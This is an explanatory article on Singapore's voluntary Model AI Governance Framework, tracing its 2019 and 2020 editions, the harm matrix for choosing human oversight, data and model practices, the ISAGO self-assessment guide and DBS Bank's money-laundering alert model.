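# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, First and Second Editions, 2019 to 2020

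## The first edition, January 2019: origins, scope and human oversight

The Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework) is a voluntary guide for private organisations that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), published the first edition on 23 January 2019 and the second on 21 January 2020. The guide covers who inside a company should be responsible for an AI system, how much control a person should keep over its decisions, how to manage the data and models behind it, and what to tell customers.

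The PDPC is primarily an enforcement body. Singapore set it up on 2 January 2013 to administer the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), the country's binding data protection law. According to its *About Us* page, the PDPC aims to balance protecting people's data with letting organisations use it for legitimate purposes. Section 5 of the PDPA designates the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA) as the PDPC, so the two are legally the same body. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), the government formed IMDA on 1 October 2016 by restructuring two older agencies for telecommunications and media. IMDA regulates those sectors and is also responsible for developing Singapore's digital industry. The agency that wrote guidance on restraint in using AI was therefore also trying to get more companies to use it, and the minister's foreword to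 the first edition gives both purposes in a single sentence.

### From the discussion paper to Davos

IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018) describes three linked projects that the agency announced on 5 June 2018: a discussion paper from the PDPC, an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, and a five-year research programme at Singapore Management University. The Council would use the paper to frame its discussions, and the researchers would support the Council.

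Most of the Model Framework's ideas first appeared in the PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018). In that paper, the PDPC argued that AI governance should be technology-neutral and "light-touch", because premature rules could hinder or distort the technology. It hoped that companies and trade bodies would write voluntary codes, and it offered a four-stage framework for them to draw on. An organisation would set its governance objectives, choose internal measures, manage its relations with consumers, and finally build a method for assessing risk and deciding how much to automate. The PDPC moved the last stage to second in the Model Framework. This order fits its earlier statement that the risk to the customer should determine how heavy the other measures need to be.

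A former Attorney-General, V.K. Rajah, chaired the Advisory Council, which was tasked with helping the government develop ethics standards and governance frameworks for industry to adopt voluntarily. IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists eleven members, eight of them affiliated with companies, including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, the bank DBS and the investment company Temasek. IMDA said that the members also included advocates of social and consumer interests, though none of the listed affiliations is a consumer organisation. IMDA's *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use* records that at its first meeting, in late 2018, the Council suggested many improvements to the June paper and called for wider consultation. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI pointed out in its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed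 Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) that the first edition's acknowledgements list only corporations and trade organisations.

The financial sector had its own guidance a little earlier. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, had helped with the discussion paper, and an industry committee it convened used the paper in its own work. On 12 November 2018 MAS released the resulting principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use*, 2018). *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from the Financial Inclusion Global Initiative (FIGI), prints the short principles in full. Under them, a financial firm should not systematically disadvantage a person or group through AI-driven decisions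 unless it can justify doing so. It should hold those decisions to at least the ethical standards it applies to human decisions, and it is responsible for models it buys as well as those it builds. Customers should be able to get explanations on request and to appeal decisions.

Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, S. Iswaran, announced the Model Framework on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. IMDA (2019) described it as the first in Asia to give companies detailed guidance they could use immediately, and released it for public consultation and pilot adoption. PDPC's *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019) set 30 June 2019 as the deadline for feedback. The government and the Forum also signed an agreement to discuss the framework with companies, collect practical examples and develop a way for regulators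 and certifiers to measure whether an organisation was using AI responsibly.

In IMDA's *Transcript of Interview with Minister S Iswaran at the World Economic Forum* (2019), Iswaran explained why Singapore launched the guide at Davos. He said the venue would underscore Singapore's standing in technology policy and bring in comments from abroad, and that the Forum could spread the guide among businesses. He stressed that it was "not a set of prescriptive rules", since he thought AI was too new for firm ones, but said that working with industry could show what rules might eventually look like. Asked whether the guide would put companies off Singapore, he answered that industry had helped to shape it and should find that most of it fell within what it already thought important. If so, companies were more likely to adopt the guide, but less likely to change what they did because of it.

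### A voluntary document and its limits

The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), the first edition, takes what the PDPC calls an accountability-based approach, in which an organisation chooses its own measures and must be able to show and justify them. The organisation can adopt only the parts of the framework that fit its circumstances. The PDPC asked that any use of AI that departs from the organisation's corporate values be a conscious decision with a clear, written rationale. A written record would also help the organisation answer challenges from individuals, other businesses or regulators.

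The PDPC called the guide agnostic because it applies to any algorithm or method of data analysis, any underlying software or storage, and any sector, although a sector may add its own requirements, as finance had done. However, the PDPC aimed the guide at organisations deploying AI "at scale", and excluded those that merely install an update to commercial off-the-shelf software that happens to include AI features. It also acknowledged that its advice on data suits models trained on large datasets better than simple decision trees or methods that need little data.

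An organisation that adopts the guide must still comply with the PDPA and every other statute. The PDPC offered only the assurance that adoption would help the organisation demonstrate accountable practices in handling data. Remolina and Seah (2019), in *How to address the AI Governance discussion*, count this as an incentive to join the pilot. The incentive is modest and falls well short of a safe harbour, which is a promise that a regulator will not penalise those who comply. Remolina and Seah's paper is the text of a speech by the director of the Singapore Management University centre that ran the government's research programme, on a grant of S$4.5 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. It is therefore better evidence of how the project's supporters understood the guide than of how companies received it.

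The detailed advice is based on two guiding principles. Organisations that use AI in decision-making should make the process explainable, transparent and fair, and AI solutions should be human-centric, so that people's interests, including their well-being and safety, come first in design and use. The PDPC admitted that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness could not be achieved and asked organisations to strive towards them. Neither principle includes a test of fairness like the one MAS gave banks and insurers. The PDPC also said it was not trying to add to the many existing lists of ethical principles. It put a glossary of other bodies' principles in an annex and expected each organisation to write its own principles.

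In the first edition, the PDPC set aside data sharing between organisations, legal liability for AI (including who pays when a system injures someone), intellectual property, and effects on society at large, such as those on employment and competition, unequal access to AI products, and AI falling into the wrong hands. It expected the university research centre or other forums to take up these issues. The guide also does not cover the risk that a cyber-attack causes catastrophic failure at an organisation that depends heavily on AI.

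The framework's advice covers four areas: internal governance, the choice of decision-making model (how far a human stays involved), operations management and customer relationship management. Operations management includes data practices and measures to make models explainable, repeatable and traceable. Annexes cover algorithm audits and UCARE.AI, a company that estimates hospital bills.

### Internal governance

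The PDPC wanted companies to build on the structures they already had. A company can handle the risks of AI within its existing enterprise risk management system, and can treat ethical questions as matters of corporate value, to be handled by an ethics review board or similar body. Where a central committee alone would be too remote, the PDPC suggested giving some ethical judgement to the people who make day-to-day decisions. It said that the sponsorship, support and participation of top management and the board were crucial.

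The PDPC also recommended making someone clearly responsible for each stage of an AI deployment and giving them proper training and resources. Where it helps, a company should set up a coordinating body with members from across the organisation. The people in charge of assessing risk should ask who is most vulnerable to the system, how it affects them, how large the effect is and how to hear from them. Others should decide on the level of human oversight, manage the training and selection of models, monitor the models after launch and review what the company tells its customers. Staff who work with the system need to know how to interpret its output.

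The remaining measures are risk controls. An organisation should make reasonable efforts to check that its training data suit the purpose, and should assume that virtually no dataset is free of bias. It should have a reporting system that brings problems with a deployed model to the right level of management. Monitoring can be partly automatic, for instance by having a system report a confidence level for each prediction, so that a small staff can oversee many decisions. The PDPC also says that key people should hand over what they know when they leave, and that a reorganisation should prompt a review of the whole arrangement.

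These are familiar corporate practices applied to AI, which makes them easier to adopt, but their effect depends on how the company is already run. A company whose risk department has little say over which products launch could follow this part of the guide and still have nobody able to stop a bad launch, because the PDPC asked for "some or all" of these features and specified no powers for the people in these roles.

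### Three levels of human oversight

The Model Framework recommends that an organisation decide what it wants from an AI system, such as more consistent decisions or lower costs, and weigh that against the risks before deciding how closely people should supervise the system. The balance can differ from place to place. The PDPC gave the example of gaming advertisements, which are acceptable in one country and not in another. It also noted that some risks appear only in the aggregate. If enough investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm, they may move together and make the whole market more volatile.

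The PDPC uses the term "human-in-the-loop" for an arrangement in which the AI only makes recommendations and no decision takes effect until a person acts. A doctor might use AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, but the doctor makes the final decision on both. The PDPC asked that the system give the doctor enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors behind a recommendation and the weight of each.

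Human-out-of-the-loop is at the other end. The AI decides, and no person can override the decision as it is made. A shopping site uses this approach when it suggests products to customers based on their profiles and past behaviour. An airline might also use it by feeding a model's forecasts of demand and disruption directly into the software that optimises its schedule.

Human-over-the-loop lies between the two, and in 2019 it was the least settled of the three ideas. The first edition defines it as a model in which people can adjust parameters while the algorithm runs. Its example is GPS navigation, where the system offers several routes, the driver picks one, and the driver can change the parameters on the way if the road is congested. But the driver seems to be in the loop. Elsewhere in the same document, the PDPC wrote that the user of a navigation system decides which route to take,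 which is close to its description of the doctor. The discussion paper had used the same example but defined the model as one in which a person has already made a choice and wants options for carrying it out. Neither definition mentions a supervisor who watches the system and can step in. The PDPC explained that role only in the second edition, according to the summary of updates in its 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*.

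To choose among the levels, an organisation uses a two-by-two grid, which can be called the harm matrix, with the probability of harm to an individual on one side and its severity on the other. The organisation estimates both for the decision in question and uses the resulting cell to identify how much human involvement it needs. The PDPC set no thresholds for "high" or "low" and assigned no level of oversight to any cell of the general grid. It also left organisations to define harm, reasoning that harm varies by context, as between a wrong diagnosis and a wrong suggestion about clothes. In its earlier discussion paper, the PDPC had been more definite on both points. It counted physical, psychological, emotional and economic harm, and said that a decision with high probability and high severity of harm might call for a human in the loop, along with governance measures focused on repeatability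 and traceability. It added, more tentatively, that the organisation might then see no need to tell customers much about its internal processes, since the decision was no longer automated.

The grid is hardest to apply when harm is severe but unlikely. Multiplying severity by probability could make a rare disaster look no worse than a frequent nuisance, and the first edition has no general rule against doing so. Under a separate provision for safety-critical systems, a person must be able to take control, with enough information from the AI to make meaningful decisions, or to shut the system down safely where taking control is not possible. Remolina and Seah read the framework more strictly, so that severe harm always calls for more human involvement and a human should make the final call whenever life is at stake. The drafters may well have intended this, but the power to take over a running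 system is a weaker safeguard than requiring a person's approval before the system acts.

### The online food shop

The PDPC applied the matrix to one example, an online shop that wants to use AI to fully automate food product recommendations to customers based on their browsing and purchase histories. IMDA's *Example of Recommendation*, a version of the example that accompanied the Davos release, also gives the commercial objective as operational efficiency.

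The shop first defines the harm. In the PDPC's version, this can be a recommendation that does not address what the customer perceives as a need, such as an offer of biscuits to someone who wants rice. The shop then estimates the severity as low, because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability of harm may be high or low, depending on how good the system is, but the shop does not have to find out which. With low severity, both remaining cells lead to a human-out-of-the-loop system, with no human intervention.

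The example also includes a regular review. The PDPC observed that the system might consistently promote sugary drinks to certain individuals. It said that, given heightened concern about diabetes, the shop should consider adjusting the model to promote such drinks less.

This warning is hard to reconcile with the steps before it. Customers who see sugary drinks every week still decide for themselves whether to buy, so if free choice made the severity low at the start, it should make it low here too. The recommendations may also suit the customers' perceived needs perfectly, in which case no harm has occurred under the shop's definition. The warning relies on a different definition of harm, damage to health rather than a disappointing suggestion, and it covers months of recommendations rather than one. Had the shop begun with the discussion paper's list of harms, it would have considered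 physical harm from the start. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as harm, which someone has to do before the matrix can give an orderly answer.

It is also unclear what level of oversight the matrix would imply after the review. If the shop now rates severity as high, the matrix implies more human involvement, but no shop could have staff approve every suggestion. The PDPC's remedy was to change the model and leave it running without a human, which is surely more practical but does not depend on the choice of oversight level. In its defence, the PDPC described the case as a simple illustration using clear-cut norms, and invited organisations to test the method on harder cases. A year later, it added the nature and reversibility of harm, and operational feasibility, to the factors organisations can consider.

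### Data practices

The first edition's most concrete advice concerns data, which organisations usually have to revisit when they adjust a model. The PDPC wanted each deployed model to have an owner in one of the organisation's departments, even if an outside supplier had trained it. It also wanted the departments responsible for data quality, training and model selection to work together.

The owner should know the data's lineage, meaning where the data came from, how the organisation collected, curated and moved them, and how it keeps them accurate. The organisation can trace lineage backwards from use to source, forwards from source to use, or in both directions. A written provenance record lets it track an error to its origin. The PDPC accepted that organisations cannot always trace data to their origin, for example when a trusted third party supplies a dataset that mixes several sources.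 It asked organisations in such cases to assess and manage the risk of using the dataset.

Data quality depends on several separate factors. An accurate dataset may still be incomplete, out of date or from an unreliable source. It may also have suited the purpose it was collected for but be irrelevant to the new one. Joining datasets can introduce errors, and so can the people who filter, label or edit the entries.

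The PDPC concentrated on two common types of bias. Selection bias arises when the data do not fully represent the setting in which the model will work. A face recognition system trained only on Asian faces will do badly in a population that includes others, and a weekday count of vehicles in the central business district will under-represent bicycles if someone uses it to model transport across Singapore. Measurement bias comes from the instrument, as when a camera with its colour filter switched off skews every picture in the same direction. Using a variety of reliable sources and keeping the dataset as complete as possible help reduce bias. The PDPC warned against removing attributes too early, because this can make bias harder to find. An organisation that deletes the column for race or sex to make its model fair may then be unable to check whether the model treats the groups differently.

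The PDPC recommended testing a model on data that was not used to train it. Organisations with a large dataset should split it into parts for training, testing and validation, use the test data to measure accuracy and, where applicable, compare results across demographic groups. (The PDPC put validation after testing, whereas machine-learning practitioners more often use "validation" for the earlier step and "testing" for the last.) Organisations that work with small datasets or adapt a pre-trained model may not be able to split their data this way, and should then use other safeguards against systematic bias.

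Finally, an organisation should review its datasets periodically and, where necessary, update them with new data from the system in use. The PDPC warned that this can introduce what it called reinforcement bias, because data that have already passed through a model can strengthen whatever tendency the model had. At the food shop, customers who bought sugary drinks because the system recommended them would leave purchase records that make the recommendation look correct, and a model retrained on those records would recommend the drinks again.

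## The second edition, January 2020: what changed and why

The PDPC collected comments on the first edition during the first half of 2019 and released the second at Davos in January 2020. It kept the four areas of advice and both guiding principles, but now asked organisations to follow the first principle only "as far as possible". Most of the new material concerns how to check a model and what to tell the people it affects. The PDPC also softened the tone of the advice, a change it left out of its summary of updates.

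### The 2019 consultation

Rahmat Lim's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework for public consultation*, a law firm's notice, says the PDPC wanted practical examples to illustrate the guide and experiences of implementing it. Companies were best placed to supply both, and neither request invited much discussion of the guide's design, but at least two groups commented on the design anyway. LawTech.Asia, which writes about law and technology, responded on 24 June 2019 with a version of the framework adapted for legal technology firms. It thought the PDPC should elaborate on some of its guidelines and be more specific about their purpose.

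The Non-Profit Working Group on AI followed two days later with an annotated copy of the whole first edition. Its members came from DataKind SG, Effective Altruism SG, universities and the data science profession, and had met regularly over three months. The PDPC thanked both groups in the second edition's acknowledgements but did not say which comments led to which changes, so some of the matches below may be coincidences.

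The closest match concerns decisions people make with help from AI. In 2019 the PDPC wrote that a decision a person had reviewed before confirming was no different from one made without AI, which implied that the customer had no special claim to a second review. The Working Group objected that the AI chooses which options the reviewer sees, and that people who supervise a machine grow complacent, citing the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The PDPC deleted the passage but did not adopt the group's suggestion that a company consider whether the AI was explainable and whether the reviewer had understood how it produced the options.

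The group also wanted the guide to cover AI that does not make decisions, such as search engines, chatbots and image generators. These can still do harm, for example when a speech system understands only American or British accents. The group proposed renaming the section on decision-making models "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight". The PDPC chose "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making", adopting the emphasis on oversight but still limiting the section to decision-making. It also expanded its definition of AI to mention outputs such as predictions, recommendations and classifications. The definition does not mention generated content, although in the foreword to the same edition the minister cites the text generator GPT-2 as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

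The PDPC partly met several of the group's other requests. The group wanted consumers to be able to challenge any AI output that affects them, and the PDPC suggested a channel for contesting certain categories of decision. The group also wanted guidance on off-the-shelf AI. The PDPC kept its exclusion for software updates that happen to include AI, but added a list of what a company may need to learn from its supplier, including the training data, the variables in the model and the safeguards against bias. It also added advice on testing models against hostile inputs, but still did not cover catastrophic failure from cyber-attacks.

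The group had less success when it asked for firmer standards. It wanted a proper definition of fairness, and it thought "human-centric" was so vague that it could describe a cigarette advertiser who understood smokers very well. It asked what AI system a well-intentioned company might build that would not be human-centric. The PDPC did not add a definition of either term. It also did not adopt the group's proposals for confidential reporting by employees or for a list of characteristics, such as race and disability, on which a company would try not to discriminate. The group had criticised the UCARE.AI annex for treating automation as evidence of fairness, since almost any company with an automated system could make the same claim. The PDPC dropped that annex and published a separate Compendium of Use Cases.

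In the foreword, the minister also credited feedback from Singapore's participation in two international bodies, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group and the OECD's Expert Group on AI. He did not say what either body had contributed. Their influence is visible in the annex of ethical principles, where the PDPC cites an OECD recommendation and a Commission communication as new sources and adds an entry on accountability.

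### Seven measures for models

In the first edition, the PDPC discussed explainability, repeatability and traceability as ways to make algorithms more transparent, and gave separate advice on regular tuning. The second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* adds robustness, reproducibility and auditability, for a total of seven measures. The first edition had included robustness and auditability in its glossary but gave no practices for them.

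A model is explainable if someone can explain how it functions and how it arrived at a particular prediction. If nobody can, the company can still explain how it uses the prediction in its decision. The PDPC suggested that companies record how they trained and selected the model. It also listed supplementary tools, such as surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate the original and give some idea of what drives its predictions. Companies may withhold details that would help people evade fraud or money-laundering checks, or that would expose confidential business information.

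The PDPC doubted that a technical account would help most customers. It suggested counterfactual explanations, such as telling a rejected borrower that "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". This gives the borrower something to act on without describing the model, though it leaves out other changes that might have worked equally well. A company could also compare the borrower with similar customers, who in the first edition's example had received a different decision and in the second edition's had received a similar one. The second edition's example is less useful to a borrower who suspects unfair treatment, since evidence of unfairness would come from similar people who were approved.

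When a model is hard to explain, companies can check instead whether it is repeatable, meaning that it makes the same decision each time it is given the same scenario. This gives some assurance of consistency but doesn't show that the decision is good, since a model that rejected every applicant from one district would be repeatable. A model is reproducible if an independent team, using the company's documentation and the same AI method, gets the same results. A repeatable model might not be reproducible if, say, the documentation omitted a step that the company's engineers took for granted.

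The PDPC lists counterfactual fairness testing under repeatability. The tester changes a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, and checks whether the decision stays the same. The Working Group had asked the PDPC to treat this test separately and to warn about proxies, but the PDPC did neither. Proxies are variables that closely track a sensitive attribute, as language often tracks race in Singapore. The warning would have been useful because a model that never receives an applicant's race will pass a test that changes only race, even if it penalises speakers of one language.

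Robustness is a system's ability to cope with errors and invalid input. A company can test for errors it foresees, and can work with developers on adversarial testing, the search for inputs that make the model fail. The PDPC noted that changes to an input too small for a person to notice can produce senseless results, and that no model is perfectly robust. It also warned that models that keep learning after launch may start to behave unpredictably.

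Regular tuning means refreshing a model with new data as customers' behaviour or the company's objectives change. In both editions, the PDPC paired this with advice to test under realistic conditions. Its example is a warehouse robot that has to avoid people. If everyone in the tests wears a white lab coat, the robot may learn to avoid only people dressed that way.

A company makes a model traceable by documenting its decisions in a form that is easy to understand. In 2020 the PDPC extended this to the datasets and processes behind the decisions, including data gathering and labelling. One example is a self-driving car's "black box" recorder, which logs when the system takes control or asks the driver to take over. Auditability is a system's readiness for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes. A company can prepare by keeping a central log of where its data came from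 and what problems it met. It does not have to publish its intellectual property.

The PDPC suggested that companies choose among the seven measures rather than apply all of them everywhere. They would first identify the features with the greatest impact on stakeholders, then pick the measures that would do most to build those stakeholders' trust. The PDPC described explainability (or repeatability, for models that are hard to explain), robustness and regular tuning as essential enough to include to some extent in any deployment. Reproducibility, traceability and auditability need more resources and may be relevant only to specific features or scenarios. Traceability, one of three general concepts in the first edition, thus became a measure a company might use selectively, depending on the likely harm, how far it has already tried out the system, and what its industry's regulators require.

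Choosing measures by their effect on trust fits the government's stated purpose. Computer Weekly's *Singapore updates model AI governance framework* reports that Iswaran said at Davos that the aim was "to engender trust in this technology". But the measures that reassure people are not always the ones that find faults. Customers will notice a clear explanation on a website but will probably never hear about adversarial testing. The PDPC reduced this problem by putting robustness in the essential group, though adversarial testing is still something to reserve for selected features because of its cost.

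### Disclosure, opting out and human review

The PDPC renamed the section on customer relationships "Stakeholder interaction and communication", and recognised that regulators, business partners and employees need different information from customers. The section still concentrated on consumers. A company can tell them that a product uses AI, why it does, and how the company has reduced the risks. It can also explain how a decision may affect them and whether they can reverse it. For instance, a poor credit rating may lead several lenders to refuse a loan, but the applicant may be able to change the outcome with more evidence of creditworthiness.

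How much to tell customers about AI depends on the stage they have reached. A general product description can mention AI to someone still deciding whether to buy. A regular user of an AI feature may need to know why it behaves as it does, and may want settings to influence it. The most detailed information is for people affected by a decision.

The PDPC recommended a written policy on what explanations to give and when. In 2020 it added a "principle of equivalence", under which a company applies the same standards of disclosure to AI decisions as to human ones. The Working Group had asked for the broader MAS principle, which covers ethical standards as a whole. Equivalence in disclosure may not achieve much where the standard for human decisions was low, since a lender that never gave reasons for refusing a loan could still give none.

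Customers have no general right under the guide to opt out of AI. The company decides whether to offer the option, and whether to offer it by default or only on request, after considering six factors:

- the degree of risk or harm to the individual
- whether the decision is reversible
- whether there is another way to make the decision
- the cost of that alternative
- the complexity of running two systems in parallel
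- technical feasibility

Only the first two factors are mainly about the customer. In the first edition, the second factor was whether the harm was reversible, which can differ from whether the decision is reversible. For example, a bank can reverse a mistaken refusal after the applicant has already lost the house.

A company that offers no opt-out can offer recourse instead, such as a way to have decisions reviewed. The PDPC considered it reasonable to provide human review where a fully autonomous decision may materially affect a consumer. It also suggested a feedback channel, perhaps run by the company's data protection officer, through which customers can correct inaccurate personal data. The guide sets no deadline for a review and does not say that the reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, so a company could follow this advice with a weak review process.

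### Algorithm audits

In the second edition, the PDPC gave algorithm audits, which are technical examinations of how a model operates, a narrow role. An audit takes place only when it is necessary to discover how the algorithms work, and only in response to a regulator's request. The regulator may ask for the audit, or an AI supplier may carry one out to help a customer answer the regulator. Out-Law News (2020) highlighted this restriction in its report on the changes.

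The PDPC advised looking first at the records a company already has, and auditing only when there is reason to doubt them. Its reasons were that audits are expensive, may require outside experts, can expose trade secrets and produce reports that most people cannot understand. The first edition had given much the same advice, but in 2020 the PDPC added that the regulator's request would be part of a forensic investigation.

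The Working Group had wanted specific triggers for an audit, such as a system beginning to grossly favour one demographic group, but the PDPC named none. A customer who suspects discrimination would have to persuade a regulator to investigate, probably without the evidence an audit would provide. A company can still arrange other evaluations by internal or external auditors, which the PDPC said can make a system more trustworthy.

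### From "should" to "may wish to"

The PDPC softened its wording throughout the second edition. In the 2019 text, organisations "should include some or all of the following features" in their internal governance, while in the 2020 text they "may wish to consider including features that are relevant". Organisations "should provide general information" on whether they use AI in the first edition, but "are encouraged to provide" it in the second. The most consequential change is for safety-critical systems, where "organisations should ensure that a person be allowed to assume control" became "it would be prudent for organisations to ensure" this.

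The PDPC edited the wording extensively but incompletely. In 2019 it wrote that the departments responsible for data and models "must work together". In 2020 it wrote that it "would be helpful" for them to do so, but a pull quote beside the new paragraph still has "must". The PDPC also kept "should" in the two guiding principles and in the statement that organisations should write down a set of ethical principles.

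The change from "should" to encouragement can be read as a retreat. The framework relies on organisations being able to justify what they do, and an organisation that departs from a "should" has something to justify. A company whose customers cannot find out whether it uses AI could defend that more easily to a board or a regulator under the second edition, which only encourages disclosure, than under the first, which recommends it.

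The other reading is that the PDPC softened the wording to be accurate. Nothing in either edition was binding, and since the PDPC also enforces the PDPA, some companies could have mistaken its "should" for a legal duty. Softer wording also suits a guide that was now longer and more detailed, because no company could sensibly adopt every practice in it. Lawyers still treated the new edition as important. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, said organisations deploying AI at scale should consider and apply it.

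The second reading is more plausible for most of the changes, since many concern routine matters such as staff roles and readability. It works less well for safety-critical systems, because a voluntary guide can state plainly what safe practice requires and leave companies free to ignore it, as the first edition did.

### Testing the harm matrix on a driverless car

One of the PDPC's two main changes to its advice on human oversight was to explain that in a human-over-the-loop system, a person monitors the AI and can take control when something unexpected happens, such as a model failure. This added a supervisory role that was missing from the 2019 edition, but the PDPC kept that edition's satellite navigation example.

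The second edition also gave the harm matrix a smaller role. In 2019, organisations were to use the matrix to identify the required level of human involvement. In the second edition, the matrix's two factors, probability and severity of harm, are "generally two of the more important factors", and a footnote adds others: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible and the person can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. The PDPC kept the online food shop as its worked example but cut the warning about sugary drinks.

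As before, the matrix assigns no level of oversight to harm that is severe but unlikely. Driverless cars fall into this gap, because any single trip is very unlikely to end in a fatal crash, but the harm would be as severe as it could be. That harm would also be physical and irreversible, so the first two new factors favour close human involvement. The third does not, since the footnote itself gives driverless vehicles as a case where keeping a human in the loop would be impractical. The PDPC did not say which factor should prevail, but it did in effect rule out the stricter reading by Remolina and Seah, in which a human always makes the final decision when life is at stake.

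Under the separate advice on safety-critical systems, a person who cannot approve each movement of the car should at least be able to take over or, failing that, shut it down safely, which points to human-over-the-loop. But there may be too little time to take over, just as there is too little to approve each movement. A passenger who has been reading for half an hour may need several seconds to understand what is happening, and the car may have one. This was the Working Group's concern about complacent drivers. Shutting down is not always safe either, since a car that stops in the fast lane of an expressway creates a new danger. The real protection would have to come from the car's ability to detect a fault and pull over, and from extensive testing beforehand, neither of which is a level of human oversight.

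Probability is also harder to assess than the matrix implies. If a fatal crash occurs once in ten million trips, the risk to one passenger on one trip is very low, but a fleet making 100,000 trips a day would have a fatal crash about every 100 days. The matrix refers to harm from a decision about an individual, which suggests using the risk per trip, but a company deciding whether to launch the fleet surely needs the risk across all trips. The PDPC acknowledged elsewhere that some risks appear only at the level of a group, but did not build this into the matrix.

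Severity and irreversibility affect how much oversight a system needs, while feasibility affects how much it can have. When a system needs more oversight than anyone can provide, one option is not to deploy it. The PDPC came close to saying this in the framework's introduction, where it advised organisations to consider alternatives to AI if the cost of using AI ethically outweighs the expected benefits, but it did not connect that advice to the matrix. Two companies with the same car could therefore use the same matrix and extra factors, and one could launch while the other waited, each with a documented rationale that fits the framework.

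## The self-assessment guide and the company use cases

The Singapore government released two companion documents with the second edition. The Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO) turns the framework into a list of questions. The Compendium of Use Cases describes how named organisations said they had applied the framework.

### How ISAGO works

IMDA and the PDPC wrote ISAGO with the World Economic Forum, which published it as the *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). In a foreword, IMDA's chief executive thanks over 60 organisations for contributing. The acknowledgements list 44 organisations. Most are companies that sell or use AI, and none is a consumer organisation.

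The guide has 64 numbered questions in five parts. The first 3 ask why the organisation wants to use AI. The rest follow the framework's four areas, with 9 on internal governance, 4 on human involvement, 32 on operations and 16 on communication. Suggested practices appear next to the questions, and most begin with "consider". About a dozen questions, including those on safety-critical systems and opting out, are labelled "Relevant only in limited scenarios". The guide tells organisations not to attempt every practice.

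Question 3.2 shows how a passage in the framework can become a working rule. In question 3.1, an organisation checks whether it has assessed the probability and severity of harm, the two factors in the harm matrix. In question 3.2, it checks whether it then implemented "the appropriate level of human involvement". For a human-over-the-loop system, one suggested practice is to set a confidence threshold and have staff review any result below it. An insurer that chose 95% might automatically pay a claim the model was 98% confident was genuine, and send a claim at 80% to staff.

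The guide doesn't suggest a threshold. It also doesn't include a check of whether the model's confidence is accurate, which any such rule depends on. If only 70% of the claims the model rates at 98% are genuine, the insurer will pay many fraudulent claims without anyone reviewing them.

Under the same question, the guide lists three more factors: the organisation's appetite for risk, the experience of its clients' customers and the cost of manual review. Callsign, a London company that checks users' identities, gives the same three in its Compendium case, so this part of the guide may well have come from industry practice. Harm to the individual isn't among them, so an organisation could do the assessment in question 3.1 properly and then answer question 3.2 on the basis of cost.

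ISAGO is more demanding than the framework in a few places. It suggests checking which data fields act as proxies for protected attributes. The Non-Profit Working Group had wanted a warning about such proxies in the second edition, but the PDPC left it out. ISAGO also suggests setting a minimum response time for queries from the public. But it is surprisingly weak on the power to stop a project. In one arrangement it suggests, one team oversees the AI and another validates it, but neither can end the project on its own, and even if there are strong concerns they can only test further.

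The organisation answers the guide's questions itself. The guide has no score, pass mark or required outside check, and no procedure for sending the answers to anyone. Question 4.31 is whether an independent team has tried to reproduce the model's results, and question 4.32 is whether the organisation's records would support an internal or external assessment. Both are labelled "limited scenarios".

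The minister, S Iswaran, said ISAGO would help organisations "calibrate how they are making progress", Computer Weekly reported. It could help one company track its progress over time, but it is much less useful for comparing companies, since two of them could answer yes to question 3.2 with very different thresholds. A score would not necessarily have fixed this, because many of the questions don't apply to every company.

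### DBS Bank's money-laundering filter

The first volume of the PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, from January 2020, covers eight organisations: Callsign, DBS, HSBC, the drug company MSD, Ngee Ann Polytechnic, Omada Health, UCARE.AI and Visa. The PDPC said it aimed to show how organisations had "either implemented or aligned" their practices with all sections of the framework, and how they had benefited from AI. The volume is partly promotional, because the PDPC also hoped to inspire others to do the same and told readers that responsible practices would help them stand out and win trust.

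DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets, has one of the most detailed cases. Its existing surveillance system, which did not use AI, raised many false alerts about money laundering, and staff had to review them by hand. DBS built a model to predict which alerts were false.

The bank reviews all its uses of data in three stages. It first checks for legal, compliance, security and data quality problems. It then applies its own principles, which require any use of data to be purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. Finally, it checks that the model meets the technical requirements of its model governance policy. For this model, a separate committee also reviewed the analysis and the deployment plan, and the head of legal and compliance gave the final approval.

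DBS chose a human-over-the-loop approach after considering the harm matrix and other factors. Staff did not review alerts that the model classified as false alarms with high confidence. They reviewed alerts where its confidence was low, and gave those with a high risk rating a detailed review. This approach applies the threshold rule from ISAGO. DBS did not publish the threshold or its ratings for probability and severity, so readers can't see how the matrix led to the choice. The matrix is also an awkward fit here, because the harm from missing a money launderer falls mostly on people other than the customer under review.

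DBS used separate sets of alerts to build and check the model:

| Stage | Alerts | Customers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | about 8,000 | about 4,000 | one year |
| Back-test | about 4,500 | about 3,000 | six months |
| Parallel run | about 4,600 | about 2,500 | four months |

The back-test measured the model's performance on alerts that were not in its training data. In the parallel run, DBS kept the old system going alongside the new one until the bank was confident in the results. Development and testing took almost two years. The bank now checks the model's metrics every month, reviews the model every six months, and uses a dashboard to explain the results to its board and to regulators such as MAS.

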